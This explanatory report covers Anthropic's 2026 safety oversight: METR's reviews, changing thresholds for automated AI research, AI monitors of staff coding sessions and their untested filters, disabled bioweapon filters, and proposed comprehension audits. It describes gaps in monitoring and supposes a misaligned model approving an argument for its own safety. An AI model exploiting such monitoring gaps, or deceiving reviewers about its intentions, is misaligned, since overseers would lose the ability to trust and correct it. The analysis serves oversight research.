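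Anthropic seems to have responded to the review mainly with corrections. It told METR that one of the five people had never directly answered the question about the threshold and "was clearly answering something different". The original report had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and updated its review on that assumption. The larger objections to the survey remained in the updated review.

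### What later assessments rely on

By August, Anthropic had changed the threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is now met if AI capabilities are improving, or will soon improve, twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power.

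| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position on automated AI research | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | Very low risk | Survey of 16 staff |
| August | Low risk, threshold not met | Estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research |
| November 9 | New model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Assessment of that model |
| November 10 | Threshold met | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

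The new threshold addresses one of METR's criticisms, since research can double in speed without full automation. METR had also recommended tracking measures of progress such as the efficiency of algorithms. The check has improved in that respect, and it cannot saturate in the way a fixed set of tasks can.

But it is harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

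A separate METR assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). Cotra, who has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment, read it as showing that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that this does not contradict the company's statement about Mythos 5.2 the day before, which concerned only that model, while the investor statement concerned the company's research as a whole. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on what the company chooses to assess.

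Outside reviewers have also worked under very different conditions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. In November, METR had extensive access to internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for evidence about how to do research faster, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement.

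Neither review came about through the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body with the clearest power to ask for one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, pointed out that the Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

### How much of the safety testing AI now does

AI models generate test cases, grade results, and decide which records people will read. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026. Another Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded, so the figure's accuracy depends on how well that model recognises failure.

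People read very little of the raw record when the company monitors its own staff's use of Claude. In February, an AI supervisor was examining at least a tenth of the code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees, and it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a third step summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or about one for every 500 alarms.

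Anthropic tested the supervisor on staged attacks, and it caught 91 percent of the 187 attacks in the largest set. Nobody had tested the filter that followed it. If the filter removed a fifth of the true alarms, the two together would catch about 73 percent. Older Claude models had generated much of the test material, so real misconduct might look different from anything in the tests.

The employees who use the tool are not a strong check either. Claude asks them to approve some commands, but Anthropic thinks that even a simple attempt to make a command look relevant would often win their approval. Nearly everything they see is harmless, so they grow less careful. Most of them let the tool change code without asking for approval.

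AI can also let people check records that they could never read themselves. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges.

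Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had written on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. That left 62, few enough for a person to read carefully. Reading all 133 million exchanges at one a minute would take more than 250 years without a break. The search cannot measure how many harmful exchanges Sonnet 5 missed. The company could estimate that number by hiding known harmful exchanges among the others, or by having experts read a sample of what the model had cleared.

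The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's argument that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The review could catch a gap in the logic or a misquoted figure. It is weaker evidence that the argument's conclusion is right, because a model with hidden bad intentions would have a reason to approve it.

Some tests still depend on people, and these take more effort to repeat. In one, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte helped grade the results. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent and those with only the internet scored 25 percent, a ratio of about 2.5, which was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. In another, biosecurity specialists questioned the model over three days. The February report gives Opus 4's results for both tests because Anthropic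 did not repeat them for the newer Opus 4.6. A higher score might not have changed how the company handled Opus 4.6, which already had its stronger safeguards, but it would have shown how much those safeguards had to prevent.

### Volume, capability and release pressure

The different weaknesses need different remedies, which helps to separate their causes.

| Change at Anthropic | Most likely cause | What would help |
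|---|---|---|
| People review only the most critical code | Volume of code | More reviewers, better tools or less code |
| Research tests no longer rule out the danger | More capable models | Harder tests |
| Expert weapons tests not repeated | Cost or time, perhaps including release dates | More time or money for testing |
| Weapons filters off for contractors | A faulty setting | Regular checks of where safeguards are running |

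The tests would have saturated even if Anthropic had released a single model and written no more code than before, and hiring more people to run them would not have fixed this. METR has a similar problem with its own tests, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tests.

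There is less evidence that release pressure weakened the checks. METR began its official review of the February report on March 6 and sent Anthropic its final versions on April 27. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, to which the February argument did not apply. When new models arrive at that pace, a seven-week outside review will often be out of date by the time it is finished. But a slow review does not prove that the company skipped a test to meet a deadline, and neither METR's review nor Anthropic's reports document such a case.

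These causes can reinforce one another. More capable models write more code, which leaves less human attention for each change. They also help the company develop the next model sooner, so it has less time to design harder tests.

### Safety cases and required audits

New requirements address the safety argument more directly than they address the reading of code. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Requiring the argument in writing should make it easier to spot weak reasoning, like Anthropic's step from its survey to its conclusion.

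An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An annual audit can examine whether a company's safety procedures work over time, but the company could release and retire several models between audits.

When Bodkin and colleagues wrote their proposal in October, they knew of no published scheme that made further development of advanced AI depend on whether the people responsible understood what they were building. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents, but these would not measure that understanding either.

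### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly. In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts choose a piece of research work, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and question the people who directed it and accepted the results. Those people have to answer for all of the work, which may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs, no matter how much of it AI did.

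The auditors would need long-term access to the company's code, documents and plans. They would study the chosen work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. Team members could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. They would have to explain how the system works, why they designed it that way, how it can fail, and what their experiments showed. No one person would have to know everything, as long as someone on the team could answer each important question. They would not have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already understands.

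A team could pass, pass on condition that it fixes a minor gap, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team could show that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and require the company to withdraw affected systems. Teams could appeal to a review board, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal.

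Auditors could examine only a small share of the work, so the proposal relies on sampling. If a fraction f of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25 percent, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5 percent, 17 audits have only a 58 percent chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99 percent. These figures barely change with the amount of work the company produces, which makes sampling attractive when output is growing fast. But if all 17 teams passed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 16 percent, and nobody would have questioned the teams behind the rest of the work.

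### Objections to comprehension audits

Teams might cram for the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues answer that short notice would leave little time for this, and that people would have less reason to pretend because individuals would not be punished for failure. The second reply is weak. A failed audit would stop a release, so colleagues and managers would press the team to pass even if its members' jobs were safe.

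Auditors could be under pressure too, because there are few leading AI companies and an auditing firm that lost access to one would lose much of its business. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory external audits by firms that the company does not choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access comparable to that of employees, which would make the audits practical, but neither has promised to have its staff's understanding tested. Companies could also easily weaken voluntary audits if a competitor moved faster without them.

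A company might also blame its researchers for systems that nobody could reasonably understand. To prevent this, the proposal holds teams responsible collectively and limits the questions to what people can know. How well that works would depend on the auditors' judgement, because it will not always be easy to distinguish a design that a team should understand from model behaviour that nobody can explain.

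A deeper disagreement is whether people need to understand the work at all. If AI reviewers find more faults than people do, a company might do better to spend its money on more AI review. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has made a strong case that it is adequate. Anthropic's published figures are not yet strong evidence of that, because they don't show what its AI reviewers miss. The reply would be weaker if AI review caught nearly all the faults planted in tests, including deliberate sabotage.

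Researchers could understand a training method well enough to explain it and still overlook one malicious line in the code that runs it. The audits would be better at revealing when a team had accepted an experiment's result without knowing how its agents produced it, so a company would also need tests for faults.

Nobody has tried the method at a leading AI company yet, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They suggest a pilot in which a failure would not oblige the company to stop anything. This could show how often teams fail and whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade, but not whether a company would delay a release after a failure.
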